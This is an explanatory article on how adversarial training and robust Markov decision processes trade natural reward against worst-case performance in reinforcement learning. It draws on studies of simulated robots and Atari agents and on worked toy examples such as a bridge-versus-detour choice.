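# What adversarial training costs a policy in reward and speed

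## How policies are adversarially trained and how the cost is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward next time. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to its next action. Today this rule is usually a neural network. Researchers have trained policies to play games, control robots, drive cars and manage power grids. Many of these policies are brittle. A small sensor error, or a floor more slippery than the simulated one, can topple a robot that walked well a moment earlier.

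Adversarial training is the most used defence against deliberate attacks on such policies, according to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024). The policy trains alongside an adversary that tries to lower its reward by corrupting its observations, applying forces to the agent, altering the physics or choosing the environment. Policies trained this way usually cope better with interference, but researchers disagree about whether they do worse without it. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) reported in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that simulated robots trained against an adversary that pushed them earned more reward than ordinary ones, even when nothing was pushing them. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025), similar robots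 trained against an adversary that falsified their observations earned 32 to 72 percent less than ordinary ones. The two teams used different adversaries, so "robust" meant different things in the two papers.

### States, actions and reward

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward r. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

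Gymnasium's documentation page *Hopper* describes a standard test task in which a two-dimensional, one-legged robot has to hop forward. The policy receives eleven numbers (height, angles, velocities) and returns three torques, for the thigh, leg and foot joints. Each step lasts 0.008 seconds of simulated time. The reward per step is 1 point for staying upright plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a tiny penalty for large torques. The episode ends after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the torso sinks below 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees).

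The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode. Theory usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, and the value function V^π(s) is the return that policy π earns on average when it starts from state s:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as the same reward now. Published benchmark scores are normally undiscounted sums of reward. For a hopper, this return depends on both speed and staying upright, and the score alone does not separate them. A hopper that moves at 2 metres per second for all 1,000 steps scores about 3,000, and so does one that moves at 4 metres per second and falls at step 600.

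Much of the evidence comes from Hopper and three other robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Walker2d is a two-dimensional, two-legged robot that has to walk forward using six joints. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional, two-legged runner, also with six joints, whose reward grows with its forward speed. Ant is a three-dimensional, four-legged robot that has to coordinate eight joints to move forward.

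### The two objectives

Standard training looks for the policy with the highest value:

max over π of V^π

Adversarial training puts a second optimisation inside the first:

max over π, min over ν of V^(π∘ν)

Here ν is the adversary and π∘ν is the policy acting under its interference. For each candidate policy, the inner minimization finds the adversary that lowers its value most, and the outer maximization picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. If the adversary can choose to do nothing, the inner minimum cannot exceed V^π. If the adversary has no power, the second objective reduces to the first.

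In the method of Pinto and colleagues, the policy and the adversary are both small networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each.

1. Freeze the adversary's network.
2. Run a batch of episodes. At every step both networks receive the state, the policy sets the torques, the adversary sets its forces, and the simulator computes what happens. The policy receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r.
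3. Update the policy's parameters towards higher return, and repeat with fresh episodes for a set number of updates.
4. Freeze the policy and run new episodes, this time updating the adversary towards lower return for the policy.
5. Start again from the top.

For the walking tasks, the team ran 500 training iterations. The adversary has to keep learning because a policy can overfit to a fixed one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) also alternates between training the policy and the adversary, but its adversary falsifies observations. Li and colleagues compute the perturbation with a noisy form of gradient descent instead of using a second network.

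None of these procedures finds the inner minimum exactly. Pinto and colleagues note that the computation needed for one exact approach grows exponentially with the number of available actions, so they alternate instead. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites earlier work in which this alternation became unstable even on simple control problems with linear dynamics. In testing, too, any attack researchers run may be weaker than the worst possible one, so a score measured under attack tends to overstate how well a policy would do in the true worst case.

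### Where the adversary acts

An adversary can falsify what the policy observes without changing the true state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that locates itself by GPS and may plan a route into a wall if the reported position is wrong. The perturbation budget, ε, limits how far the adversary can change the observation. In *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022), no number in the observation may change by more than ε at any step. Li and colleagues set ε to 0.075 for Hopper, so at every step the adversary may choose a new shift of up to 0.075 in either direction for each of the eleven numbers.

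Pinto and colleagues' adversary applies forces to the robot's body, such as the foot in Hopper, and does not alter the observations. The budget is the largest force it may apply. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a public test suite for robust reinforcement learning, includes a related design in which the adversary interferes with the policy's commands. The robot carries out a weighted mix of two actions, αa + (1 − α)ā, where a comes from the policy and ā from the adversary. The budget is the adversary's share, 1 − α, so at α = 0.9 the adversary controls a tenth of every command.

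The adversary can also change the physics. In the same suite, it can set the friction in the Walker task anywhere from 0.1 to 4.0 (the normal value is 0.7), and in harder versions it sets body masses too. The budget is then a range for each parameter instead of a single number. Together these ranges form the uncertainty set, and theorists study this case as the robust Markov decision process. An adversary that can change the physics at every step has more power than one that must choose a single setting for the whole episode.

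Finally, the adversary can choose the environment before the episode begins. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) describes a search for the fixed combination of friction and body mass in which the policy does worst, which is close to the previous case. An adversary can also control more of the environment, such as the layout of a maze, with a budget that might limit the number of wall blocks. Some methods of this kind reward the adversary for regret, the gap between the best attainable return and the policy's own, because an adversary that only minimised return could build mazes with no exit.

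These budgets have no common unit, so a force on a foot can't be equated with an ε of 0.075 on a sensor. Zouitine and colleagues warn against ranking two methods by how each scores against its own adversary when the uncertainty sets differ. The attacks also work differently. Schott and colleagues point out that a false observation does harm only if it changes the policy's action, whereas a change in the dynamics, even at a single step, affects the rest of the episode.

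### Why errors compound

Adversarial training came to reinforcement learning from image classification, where an attacker alters a few pixels to make a network mislabel a photograph. Each photograph is a separate case, so the error doesn't affect the next one. In a sequential task, a wrong action leads to a new state, and the policy has to continue from there.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier that an attack fools on one image in a thousand is still 99.9 percent accurate. But if an attack has a one in a thousand chance of making a hopping robot fall at each step, the robot completes a 1,000-step episode only 37 percent of the time, and after a fall it loses all the reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode.

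Zhang and colleagues proved a bound on the loss. Let D be the largest difference between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at any falsified version of it within the budget, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Let R be the largest reward, positive or negative, that a single step can give. Then the value that the strongest observation adversary can take away is at most

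2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D

For γ = 0.9, which means looking about ten steps ahead, the factor in front of R · D is 182. For γ = 0.99, about a hundred steps, it is 19,802. A horizon ten times as long makes the bound roughly a hundred times looser, because there are more steps at which the policy can go wrong and more reward left to lose after each one. The formula gives an upper limit on the loss but predicts the actual loss poorly. With γ = 0.99 and D at just 0.01, it allows a loss of 198R, when no two policies can differ by more than 200R. The formula is useful for showing that a trainer should keep D small.

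Compounding also means that the same ε can be harmless in one state and prevent the agent from succeeding in another. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, the agent still recovers when an adversary hides nearly everything it observes. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing virtually impossible, however long the agent trains. If the bridge is the only way to the goal, the agent then loses the reward signal it needs in order to improve.

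### Measuring robustness and its cost

The natural return is what a policy earns with no adversary present. The robust return is what it earns under attack, and it means little unless the attack is specified. In Li and colleagues' results, a standard Hopper policy had a natural return of 3,081. With the same perturbation budget ε, its return fell to 2,923 under random noise (a loss of 5 percent), to 1,763 under an attack that picks the perturbation that most changes the policy's action, and to 79 against an adversary trained to defeat this policy. An attack can also raise the return. The adversarially trained Hopper scored 3,156 under an attack guided by estimates of how good each action is, compared with 2,101 under no attack.

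For this reason, researchers often run several attacks and report the worst return. Li and colleagues use six attacks and also report the relative degradation, (V^(π∘ν) − V^π)/V^π, which is the negative of the share of its natural return that a policy loses under attack.

This example uses invented figures to compare all the measures. A standard policy and a robust policy each steer a walking robot along a 20-metre course with a 30-second limit.

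| Measure | Standard policy | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural return | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Robust return, random noise | 3,800 | 2,900 |
| Robust return, learned attack | 400 | 2,100 |
| Worst return over both attacks | 400 | 2,100 |
| Relative degradation at the worst | −0.90 | −0.30 |
| Success rate, no attack | 96% | 99% |
| Success rate, learned attack | 10% | 80% |
| Mean completion time, no attack | 10 s | 14 s |
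| Mean completion time, learned attack | 11 s | 16 s |

The standard policy's degradation is (400 − 4,000)/4,000 = −0.90, and the robust policy's is (2,100 − 3,000)/3,000 = −0.30. The cost of robustness depends on the measure used. In natural return, it is 4,000 − 3,000 = 1,000, or 25 percent. In completion time, it is 4 seconds, or 40 percent. In success rate, there is no cost, since the robust policy finishes slightly more often even when not attacked.

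Relative degradation makes weak policies look better than they are, because an attack can barely reduce the return of a robot that lies still. In Li and colleagues' tests, the adversarially trained Ant lost only about 3 percent of its return under the worst attack, but its natural return was 1,709, less than a third of the standard policy's 5,381. The ratio can also drop below −1 if the return under attack is negative, as it was for the standard Ant under the worst attack.

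Average completion time depends on how unfinished runs are counted. The times in the table are averages over finished runs only, which makes the standard policy look faster under attack, at 11 seconds against 16 for the robust policy. If each failure is counted as the full 30 seconds, the standard policy averages 28.1 seconds and the robust one 18.8. The four MuJoCo tasks have no finish line, so speed affects their scores only through the reward for forward motion. Success rates appear in work on tasks with goals. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) measures how often an attacked agent reaches its own goal and how often it reaches one chosen by the attacker. Adversarial training almost halved how often the agent reached the attacker's goal.

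Results also vary a good deal between random seeds, and teams summarise them differently. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task and plotted the mean, while Li and colleagues report the median of 17 policies.

### Two meanings of average performance

"Average performance" can refer to the natural return, which is the mean return over many episodes in the unperturbed environment. It can also refer to the mean return over a distribution of environments, some slippery, some with heavier bodies. If the standard policy from the table averages 2,000 across a range of frictions and the robust one averages 2,700, the robust policy is 1,000 points worse by the first definition and 700 points better by the second. Neither average shows the worst case. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a non-robust method with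 a good average return but an extreme drop in its worst-case return.

Zouitine and colleagues use the second meaning. They average over a grid of masses and frictions and rescale the scores so that TD3, a standard algorithm, gets 0 and M2TD3, which trains against the worst dynamics, gets 1. On that scale, Pinto and colleagues' method scored 0.33 in the worst case and −0.30 on average, and its average was below TD3's in three of the five tasks. M2TD3 beat TD3 on both measures. Domain randomisation, which draws the physics at random and has no adversary, had the best average, at 1.68. These averages do not measure how each policy performs at normal mass and friction, where Pinto and colleagues had found their method ahead, so both findings can be true. The two teams also built on different base algorithms, which could explain some of the gap.

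## The case that robustness must cost reward

Let π_N be the policy that standard training looks for, the one with the highest natural return, and let π_R be the policy that adversarial training looks for, the one with the highest worst-case return. No policy has a higher natural return than π_N, so

V(π_N) − V(π_R) ≥ 0

The difference is zero only if π_R also has the highest natural return. Otherwise robustness lowers reward, and the size of the loss doesn't depend on how the policies are trained. A better optimiser or a larger network can bring each policy closer to its own optimum, but it doesn't remove the difference in natural return between the two optima.

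The argument therefore depends on how often the two optima coincide. In *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters*, Scheftelowitsch, Buchholz and colleagues (2018) studied problems in which the planner knows only an interval for each probability and reward. They remark that the best policies for the worst, average and best cases usually differ, so the planner has to compromise. They do not prove this, and in some problems one policy is best in all three cases.

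The inequality also applies only to perfectly trained policies. When training is imperfect, either method can produce the policy that earns more reward. Pinto and colleagues' simulated robots earned more after adversarial training than after ordinary training, even when nothing pushed them. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because nobody had shown that ordinary training found the best possible policy for those robots.

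### A bridge and a detour

In a hypothetical example, an agent has to cross a river. The bridge takes 4 steps and returns 6, but if an adversary pushes the agent off, the return is −12. A detour takes 8 steps and always returns 2. If p is the probability of a push, the bridge is worth

6(1 − p) − 12p = 6 − 18p

The detour is the better route once p exceeds 2/9, or about 22 percent.

Suppose that nobody pushes in ordinary conditions and that the adversary can raise p to at most 0.5. The standard policy takes the bridge, for a natural return of 6 and a worst-case return of −3. The robust policy takes the detour and gets 2 either way. Robustness lowers the natural return by 4 points and doubles the completion time, but it raises the worst-case return by 5 points. No training method can produce a policy that gets 6 when nobody pushes and 2 under attack, because no route offers both. The agent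 could take the bridge with probability q and the detour otherwise, for a natural return of 2 + 4q and a worst-case return of 2 − 5q, but it would still give up 0.8 points of natural return for each point of worst-case return it gained.

A designer who cares about both the natural return and the worst case can weight them by λ and 1 − λ. The bridge then scores 6λ − 3(1 − λ) = 9λ − 3, and the detour scores 2. When λ falls below 5/9, the better choice switches from the bridge to the detour, and the natural return drops abruptly by 4 points.

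### Robust Markov decision processes

The river crossing involves a single decision. For tasks with many decisions, theorists use the robust Markov decision process, in which the adversary picks the transition probabilities P from the uncertainty set 𝒫. The aim is

max over π, min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)

where R is the expected discounted return. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, trace the approach to work by Satia and Lave in 1973. In 2005, Iyengar, and also Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed how to solve such problems efficiently under one extra assumption, which is that the adversary picks the next-state probabilities for each pair of state and action separately. Theorists call such an uncertainty set rectangular, because it is a product of smaller sets, one per pair, just as a rectangle is a product of two intervals.

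With a rectangular set, the best worst-case value of each state satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a, min over P_sa in 𝒫_sa of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P_sa(s′) v(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The ordinary Bellman equation is the same without the minimum. An algorithm called robust value iteration solves it:

1. Start from any guess for v, such as zero everywhere.
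2. For each state and action, find the allowed probabilities that make the expression in brackets smallest.
3. Set v(s) to the largest of these minima over the available actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) explains that this update is a contraction, so each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less. With γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps cut the error to under 1 percent of its initial size. At the river, the minimum over p is −3 for the bridge and 2 for the detour, so maximizing over actions selects the detour.

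In 2013, Wiesemann and colleagues solved a more general version, s-rectangularity, in which the adversary still chooses separately at each state but its choices for different actions in that state can depend on one another. The best robust policy may then have to pick its actions at random, which is a practical drawback in some fields. In medicine, for example, a doctor would have to explain why a random number generator helped to choose the treatment (Grand-Clément, lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2026). Wiesemann and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

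### Why rectangular sets make policies over-cautious

Rectangularity makes the problem solvable because the algorithm can work on one state at a time. It also lets the adversary choose the worst case for each state independently, though variations in the physical world are rarely independent across states.

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination by crossing two bridges, for a return of 10 in still air. An east wind takes 4 points off at the first bridge, and a west wind takes 4 points off at the second. The wind keeps the same direction all day, so the worst possible return is 6. A rectangular adversary chooses the wind at each bridge separately, so it can pick the harmful wind at both, and the computed worst case is 2. If there is also a road that returns 5 in any weather, the robust policy takes the road. That choice loses 5 points in still air and at least 1 point on any windy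 day that could really happen, so it adds no safety.

Goyal and Grand-Clement raise the same problem in healthcare. A patient's chances of getting better or worse in different states of health depend on shared causes such as genetics, so they shouldn't vary independently. In their model, every transition probability is a fixed mixture of a few underlying factors. The adversary changes the factors, so a change to one affects many states together. They prove that an efficient algorithm still exists if the factors vary independently of one another, and that the best robust policy never needs to randomise.

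They compared the two kinds of uncertainty set on two small problems. In the first, a planner decides when to repair a machine that wears out over eight stages. In the second, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high drug dose for a patient who moves between five states of health and death. Higher doses earn less reward because they are more invasive. The budget τ is the most the adversary may change any single probability or, in the factor model, any single entry of a factor. The table gives the results for τ = 0.09, scaled so that the standard policy's natural return is 100.

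| Problem and uncertainty set | Natural return, robust policy | Worst case, standard policy | Worst case, robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, independent states | 97.81 | 85.46 | 86.62 |
| Machine, shared factors | 100.00 | 90.04 | 90.04 |
| Healthcare, independent states | 89.56 | 31.51 | 38.69 |
| Healthcare, shared factors | 92.92 | 35.63 | 36.56 |

The loss in natural return ranges from nothing to about 10 percent. For the machine with shared factors, the optimal robust policy was identical to the optimal standard one. In the other three rows, the robust policy lost more points of natural return than it gained in the worst case. The healthcare policy for independent states still looks worthwhile, since it raised the worst case by 23 percent for a 10 percent loss. The healthcare policy for shared factors lost 7 points of natural return and gained less than 1 in the worst case.

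That policy also changed abruptly, as the choice of route does at the river. It matched the standard policy on both measures at τ = 0.05, but at τ = 0.07 its natural return had fallen to 92.92 and its worst case was only about half a point better than the standard policy's.

Goyal and Grand-Clement also tested the policies on random changes instead of worst-case ones. They drew 10,000 sets of transition probabilities for the machine, each within 0.09 of the estimates. The policy that was robust to independent changes did worse on these random draws, averaging 95.8, while the one for shared factors, which is the standard policy, averaged 97.6.

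These problems have ten and six states, and the algorithms solve them exactly, so the measured cost comes from the objective alone, without the errors that neural networks add. The results don't show how large that cost is for a walking robot.

### Choosing a point on the trade-off

Goyal and Grand-Clement reduce over-caution by changing the uncertainty set, whereas Xu and Mannor (2006) had changed the objective in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*. They objected that pure worst-case planning treats the planner's best estimate of the parameters as just another member of the uncertainty set, even though it may be close to the truth. Such planning can therefore produce a policy that is mediocre under every possible set of parameters.

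Xu and Mannor proposed maximising the weighted sum from the river example, λ times the natural return plus 1 − λ times the worst-case return. A policy is Pareto efficient if no other policy improves one of the two returns without lowering the other. They showed that every Pareto-efficient policy maximises the weighted sum for some λ, and that every λ strictly between 0 and 1 yields a Pareto-efficient policy. When only the rewards are uncertain, the plot of the best achievable sum against λ is a chain of straight segments. In the river example, the sum stays at 2 until λ reaches 5/9 and then rises as 9λ − 3. Their algorithm moves along the chain from corner to corner and finds all the efficient trade-offs in one run, so the designer doesn't have to guess a weight beforehand.

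They tried it on a machine-maintenance problem in which running a worn machine has an uncertain cost and replacing it has a known price. Judging by the axes of their plot, the policy that ignores the worst case has an expected cost of about 16.8 and a worst-case cost of about 29.3. The policy that considers only the worst case has an expected cost of about 18.8, which is about 12 percent higher, and a worst-case cost of about 25.7, which is about 12 percent lower. The efficient policies between these two have a smaller increase in expected cost and a smaller reduction in worst-case cost.

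Uncertain transition probabilities are harder, as Xu and Mannor showed with a small counterexample. An agent goes left or right with equal probability. In the best estimate, left leads to a reward of 10 and right leads to a junction. In the worst case, left leads to the junction too. At the junction, the agent can take a certain reward of 5 or a gamble that gives 8 in the best estimate and 4 in the worst case. The designer weights the best estimate and the worst case equally.

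An agent that came from the right should gamble, because 8 + 4 is more than 5 + 5. An agent that came from the left should take the sure 5, because it can only have reached the junction if the worst case has come true, and the gamble then yields 4. The best action in the same state depends on how the agent got there.

| Policy at the junction | Natural return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure 5 | 7.5 | 5 |
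| Always gamble | 9 | 4 |
| Gamble only after coming from the right | 9 | 4.5 |

The policy with a memory gains half a point in the worst case over always gambling and loses no natural return. A policy that acts on the current state alone can't match it, so some of the return such a policy gives up for robustness is lost because it has no memory. Xu and Mannor were more pessimistic, concluding that finding the best trade-off may be intractable when transitions are uncertain.

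### When only the observations are false

In all these models the adversary changes what happens to the agent. Zhang and colleagues instead studied an adversary that falsifies the agent's observations. In their model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, the adversary can show the policy a false state from a permitted set.

For a fixed policy, finding the worst attack means solving an ordinary Markov decision process in which the adversary's actions are the false states it can show and its reward is the negative of the policy's. Finding the best policy is much harder, because each change to the policy also changes the worst attack. Zhang and colleagues proved that a policy that is best at every state may not exist.

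The proof uses three states, two actions and a discount factor of γ = 0.99. In state 1 the agent earns 1 point by taking action 2, which moves it to state 2. In states 2 and 3 it earns 1 point per step as long as it keeps taking action 1. An agent that always acts correctly earns a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 from any starting state. The adversary can show the agent any of the three states in place of the true one.

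| Policy | Value from states 1, 2, 3 with no attack | Value from states 1, 2, 3 under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action in each state | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Always action 1 | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |

The adversary defeats the first policy by showing state 2 in state 1, and state 1 in states 2 and 3. It can't affect the other two policies, because they ignore their observations. A policy that was best everywhere would have to earn at least 50 from state 1 and 100 from states 2 and 3. To earn anything from state 1, it must sometimes take action 2 in response to at least one observation. The adversary can then show that observation in state 2 or 3, where action 2 earns nothing, and the value there falls below 100, so no policy can meet both requirements.

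An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is best from every starting state. Grand-Clément calls such a policy uniformly optimal. Zhang and colleagues' result rules out only this kind of optimum. If the designer fixes how often the agent starts in each state, the policies can be ranked again. With three equally likely starting states, always taking action 1 averages 67 under attack, while flipping a coin averages 50. Later researchers found a related model in which a robust optimum exists.

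The example still supports the case that robustness must reduce reward. The coin-tossing policy loses half of its natural return from every start, and always taking action 1 loses all of it from state 1. This happens because a robust policy has to act the same way in states that the adversary can make look alike, even if they call for opposite actions, whereas at the river the safe route was simply worse. The size of the loss depends on which states the adversary can make look alike, which in this example is all of them. But an adversary that shifts a hopping robot's sensor readings by 0.075 can't make a robot in mid-air look like one on the ground unless the two readings are already close.

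### The cost depends on the uncertainty set

Even if all of these results hold, the loss of reward may be small in practice, because its size depends on the uncertainty set, which the designer chooses. In the river example, an adversary that can push with a probability of at most 0.2 lowers the value of the bridge to 2.4. The bridge is then both the robust choice and the standard one, so the robust policy loses no reward. Raising only this limit to 0.25 lowers the bridge's worst case to 1.5, so the robust policy takes the detour and gives up 4 points of natural return to gain half a point in the worst case.

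Derman and colleagues put this dependence into a formula. They proved that the worst-case value of a policy equals the value it would have under the best estimate of the world if each step carried a penalty, and that the uncertainty set determines the penalty. The simplest case has uncertain rewards only. Suppose the adversary can shift the list of rewards for the actions in a state by a vector of length α at most. The worst shift lowers the expected reward at that state by

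α · ‖π_s‖

where ‖π_s‖ is the length of the vector of action probabilities. A policy that always takes the same action has a length of 1 and pays the full α. One that splits evenly between two actions pays about 0.71α, which is why robust policies sometimes randomise. As α shrinks to zero, so does the penalty. If transitions are uncertain too, the penalty also depends on the values of the states.

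Some of the lost reward can be recovered without changing the uncertainty set, because several policies may tie for the best worst case and still differ in milder conditions. If a second detour also returned 2 in the worst case but 3 in calm conditions, a planner that considered only the worst case would rank the two detours equally. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) requires a policy to secure the best worst case first, and then to do as well as possible under less hostile dynamics. The paper proves that such policies always exist if the uncertainty at each state is independent of the others, and that computing them takes little longer than standard robust value iteration. This recovers only the reward lost by choosing badly among tied policies. There is no tie in the river example, so the method does not recover the 4 points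 lost there.

Choosing a smaller uncertainty set is therefore the more powerful remedy, but the designer needs a reason for choosing it. Xu and Mannor observed that planners often set the limits by an ad hoc rule. When the set represents statistical error, more data narrows the range of plausible dynamics and justifies a smaller set. Another option, used by Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, is to limit the attack so that the agent can still earn reward. Neither method establishes how strong a deliberate attacker will be, and data on natural disturbances such as wind reveals very little about that.

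## The case that the cost comes from how policies are optimised

In the river example, no training method can recover the 4 points, because the best route in calm conditions differs from the best route under attack. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that such conflicts are rare when the adversary can only falsify observations by small amounts. In their model, a single policy has both the highest natural return and the highest worst-case return. If a robust policy earns less than a standard one, training has failed to find the policy that is best on both measures, and better training could raise the reward.

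### When one policy is best with and without attack

Suppose a robot has to walk around a pillar. If the pillar is well to its right, the robot should pass on the left, and a sensor error of a few centimetres doesn't change that. The error matters only when the pillar is almost straight ahead, because it can then make the robot choose the wrong side.

To make this precise, let Q\*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The best action in s is the one with the highest Q\*. Let B(s) be all the false states that the perturbation budget lets the adversary show in place of s. The intrinsic neighbourhood of s contains only some of them:

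B\*(s) = { s′ in B(s) : the best action in s′ is the best action in s }

The intrinsic state-adversarial Markov decision process is a model of false observations in which the adversary must choose from B\*(s). Let π\* be the policy that is optimal without an adversary. Whichever permitted state the adversary shows, π\* takes the action it would have taken anyway, so it loses nothing under attack. For any other policy π,

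min over ν of V^(π∘ν) ≤ V^π ≤ V^(π\*) = min over ν of V^(π\*∘ν)

The first step holds because the adversary can show the true state, and the second because π\* has the highest natural return. So π\* also has the highest worst-case return. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), by the same group, assumed that perturbations leave the best action unchanged. The later paper builds this assumption into the model and argues that it excludes very little.

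The result follows almost directly from the definition, so its value depends on how many real attacks the definition leaves out. In the three-state problem with no policy that is best everywhere under attack, the adversary succeeds by making state 1 look like state 2 or 3, where the opposite action is best. The intrinsic model forbids this and allows only swaps between states 2 and 3, which do no harm, but a real attacker isn't restricted in this way.

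Li and colleagues prove that the excluded attacks matter only in states within ε of a tie between two best actions or of a sudden jump in Q\*. They estimate the volume of these states at around ε^d, where d is the number of state variables, which is negligible for a robot with many sensors. This estimate fits ties at isolated points, but ties normally form a surface between regions where different actions are best. The states within ε of that surface form a layer 2ε thick. In an eleven-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a flat boundary and an ε of 0.075 would put 15 percent of the volume in that layer. The states within the same ε of a single point would fill less than a billionth of the cube. Each mistake near the boundary may lose little reward, since the two actions are worth almost the same there if Q\* has no jumps, but the losses can add up over an episode.

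The theory also assumes a finite number of actions, but the MuJoCo robots set their torques on a continuous scale. If the best torque is proportional to the robot's tilt, every false reading of the tilt changes the best action, so the model excludes all such attacks. The attacks in the robot experiments can use any shift up to ε, so the theorem doesn't directly cover them.

### Why standard policies are still fragile

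Standard training doesn't produce robust policies, which needs explaining if the optimal policy is already robust. Li and colleagues attribute this to the way training measures error. A deep Q-network estimates Q\* for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Standard training reduces the network's average error. That average can be tiny even if the network is wrong in very small regions of the state space, and these can be spread so evenly that every state has one within ε. An adversary can then mislead the agent almost anywhere, though the agent rarely makes a mistake without interference. Li and colleagues prove that such cases exist, and that in the same problem a small maximum error limits the vulnerable states to those near where the best action actually changes.

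They therefore trained networks to reduce the largest errors instead of the average error, and tested them on four Atari video games, which have a finite set of actions. In RoadRunner, a standard network scored 41,492, but it scored 0 when an attacker could change each pixel by 1/255 of its brightness range. The new network scored 49,398 without the attack and 49,456 with it. In Freeway, the standard network scored 33.9 without the attack and 0 with it, while the new network scored 33.2 in both cases.

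These scores fit the claim that one policy can be near the best under both conditions, at least for very small perturbations. They don't show that robust training improves natural return, because the robust networks started from a trained standard network and trained for another 4.5 million steps.

### What min-max training cost on robots

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, presented by Li and colleagues at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), examines why robust training of robots still loses so much reward. They start from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy step by step and limits how far each step can move it. Their min-max version trains the same kind of network against an adversary that picks the most damaging false observation it can find.

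Both methods follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network raises the objective fastest. They stop at a first-order stationary policy, where the gradient is zero and the objective doesn't curve upwards in any direction. The best policy is one such point, but so is any policy that is merely better than those close to it. Li and colleagues prove that min-max training approaches a stationary policy, with an error that halves when the number of updates quadruples, plus a remainder that depends on how well the adversary's problem is solved. The proof doesn't guarantee that the policy is good, and it relies on smoothness and convexity conditions that they acknowledge may not hold for deep networks.

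Min-max training lowered the natural return by 32 percent on Hopper, 55 percent on Walker2d (the paper prints 56), 72 percent on HalfCheetah and 68 percent on Ant. The worst return under six attacks rose on all four robots, including from −3,107 to 1,648 on Ant and from 79 to 1,001 on Hopper. A hopper that stood still for a whole episode would also score about 1,000, so the min-max-trained Hopper policy may be doing little more than staying upright, but we can't tell from the return alone.

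The result was more extreme on Humanoid, a simulated human body with 348 observed numbers and 17 joint commands. The PPO policy scored 5,227 without attack and 910 under the worst of four attacks, while the min-max policy scored 551 and 522. Because PPO did better on both measures, a conflict between the two objectives can't explain the gap. Min-max training failed to find a policy that scored higher under attack, which is what it was meant to optimise. However, the Humanoid test left out the two adversaries trained to defeat a particular policy, which did the most damage to PPO on Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. Had they been included, the min-max policy might have scored higher than PPO under attack.

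### How a strong adversary can trap the search

The proposed explanation is that the adversary makes the objective harder to optimise by changing its shape. If each policy is a point on a map and its return is the height, an adversary can't raise any point. It barely lowers robust policies but sharply lowers fragile ones. Fragile policies often lie between robust ones, so the strongest adversary creates valleys between the peaks. Gradient ascent only climbs, so it stays on whichever peak it reaches first.

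Li and colleagues show this with a problem that has two states, two actions (A and B) and a discount factor of 0.9. In state 1, A earns a reward of −0.45 and B earns −0.1. In state 2, both actions earn 0.5. Action A moves the agent from state 1 to state 2 with a probability of 0.3 and keeps it in state 2 with a probability of 0.8. Action B leads to state 1 with a probability of 0.99 from either state. A is therefore the better choice in state 1 despite its lower immediate reward, because it gives the agent a chance to reach state 2 and stay there. The adversary can show the agent either state in place of the other. The table gives averages over the two starting states.

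| Policy | Natural return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| B in state 1, A in state 2 | 0.22 | −2.09 |
| Always B | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| A in state 1, B in state 2 | −2.09 | −2.09 |

Action A is best in both states, so the intrinsic model allows every false observation here, and always taking A is the best policy with or without an adversary.

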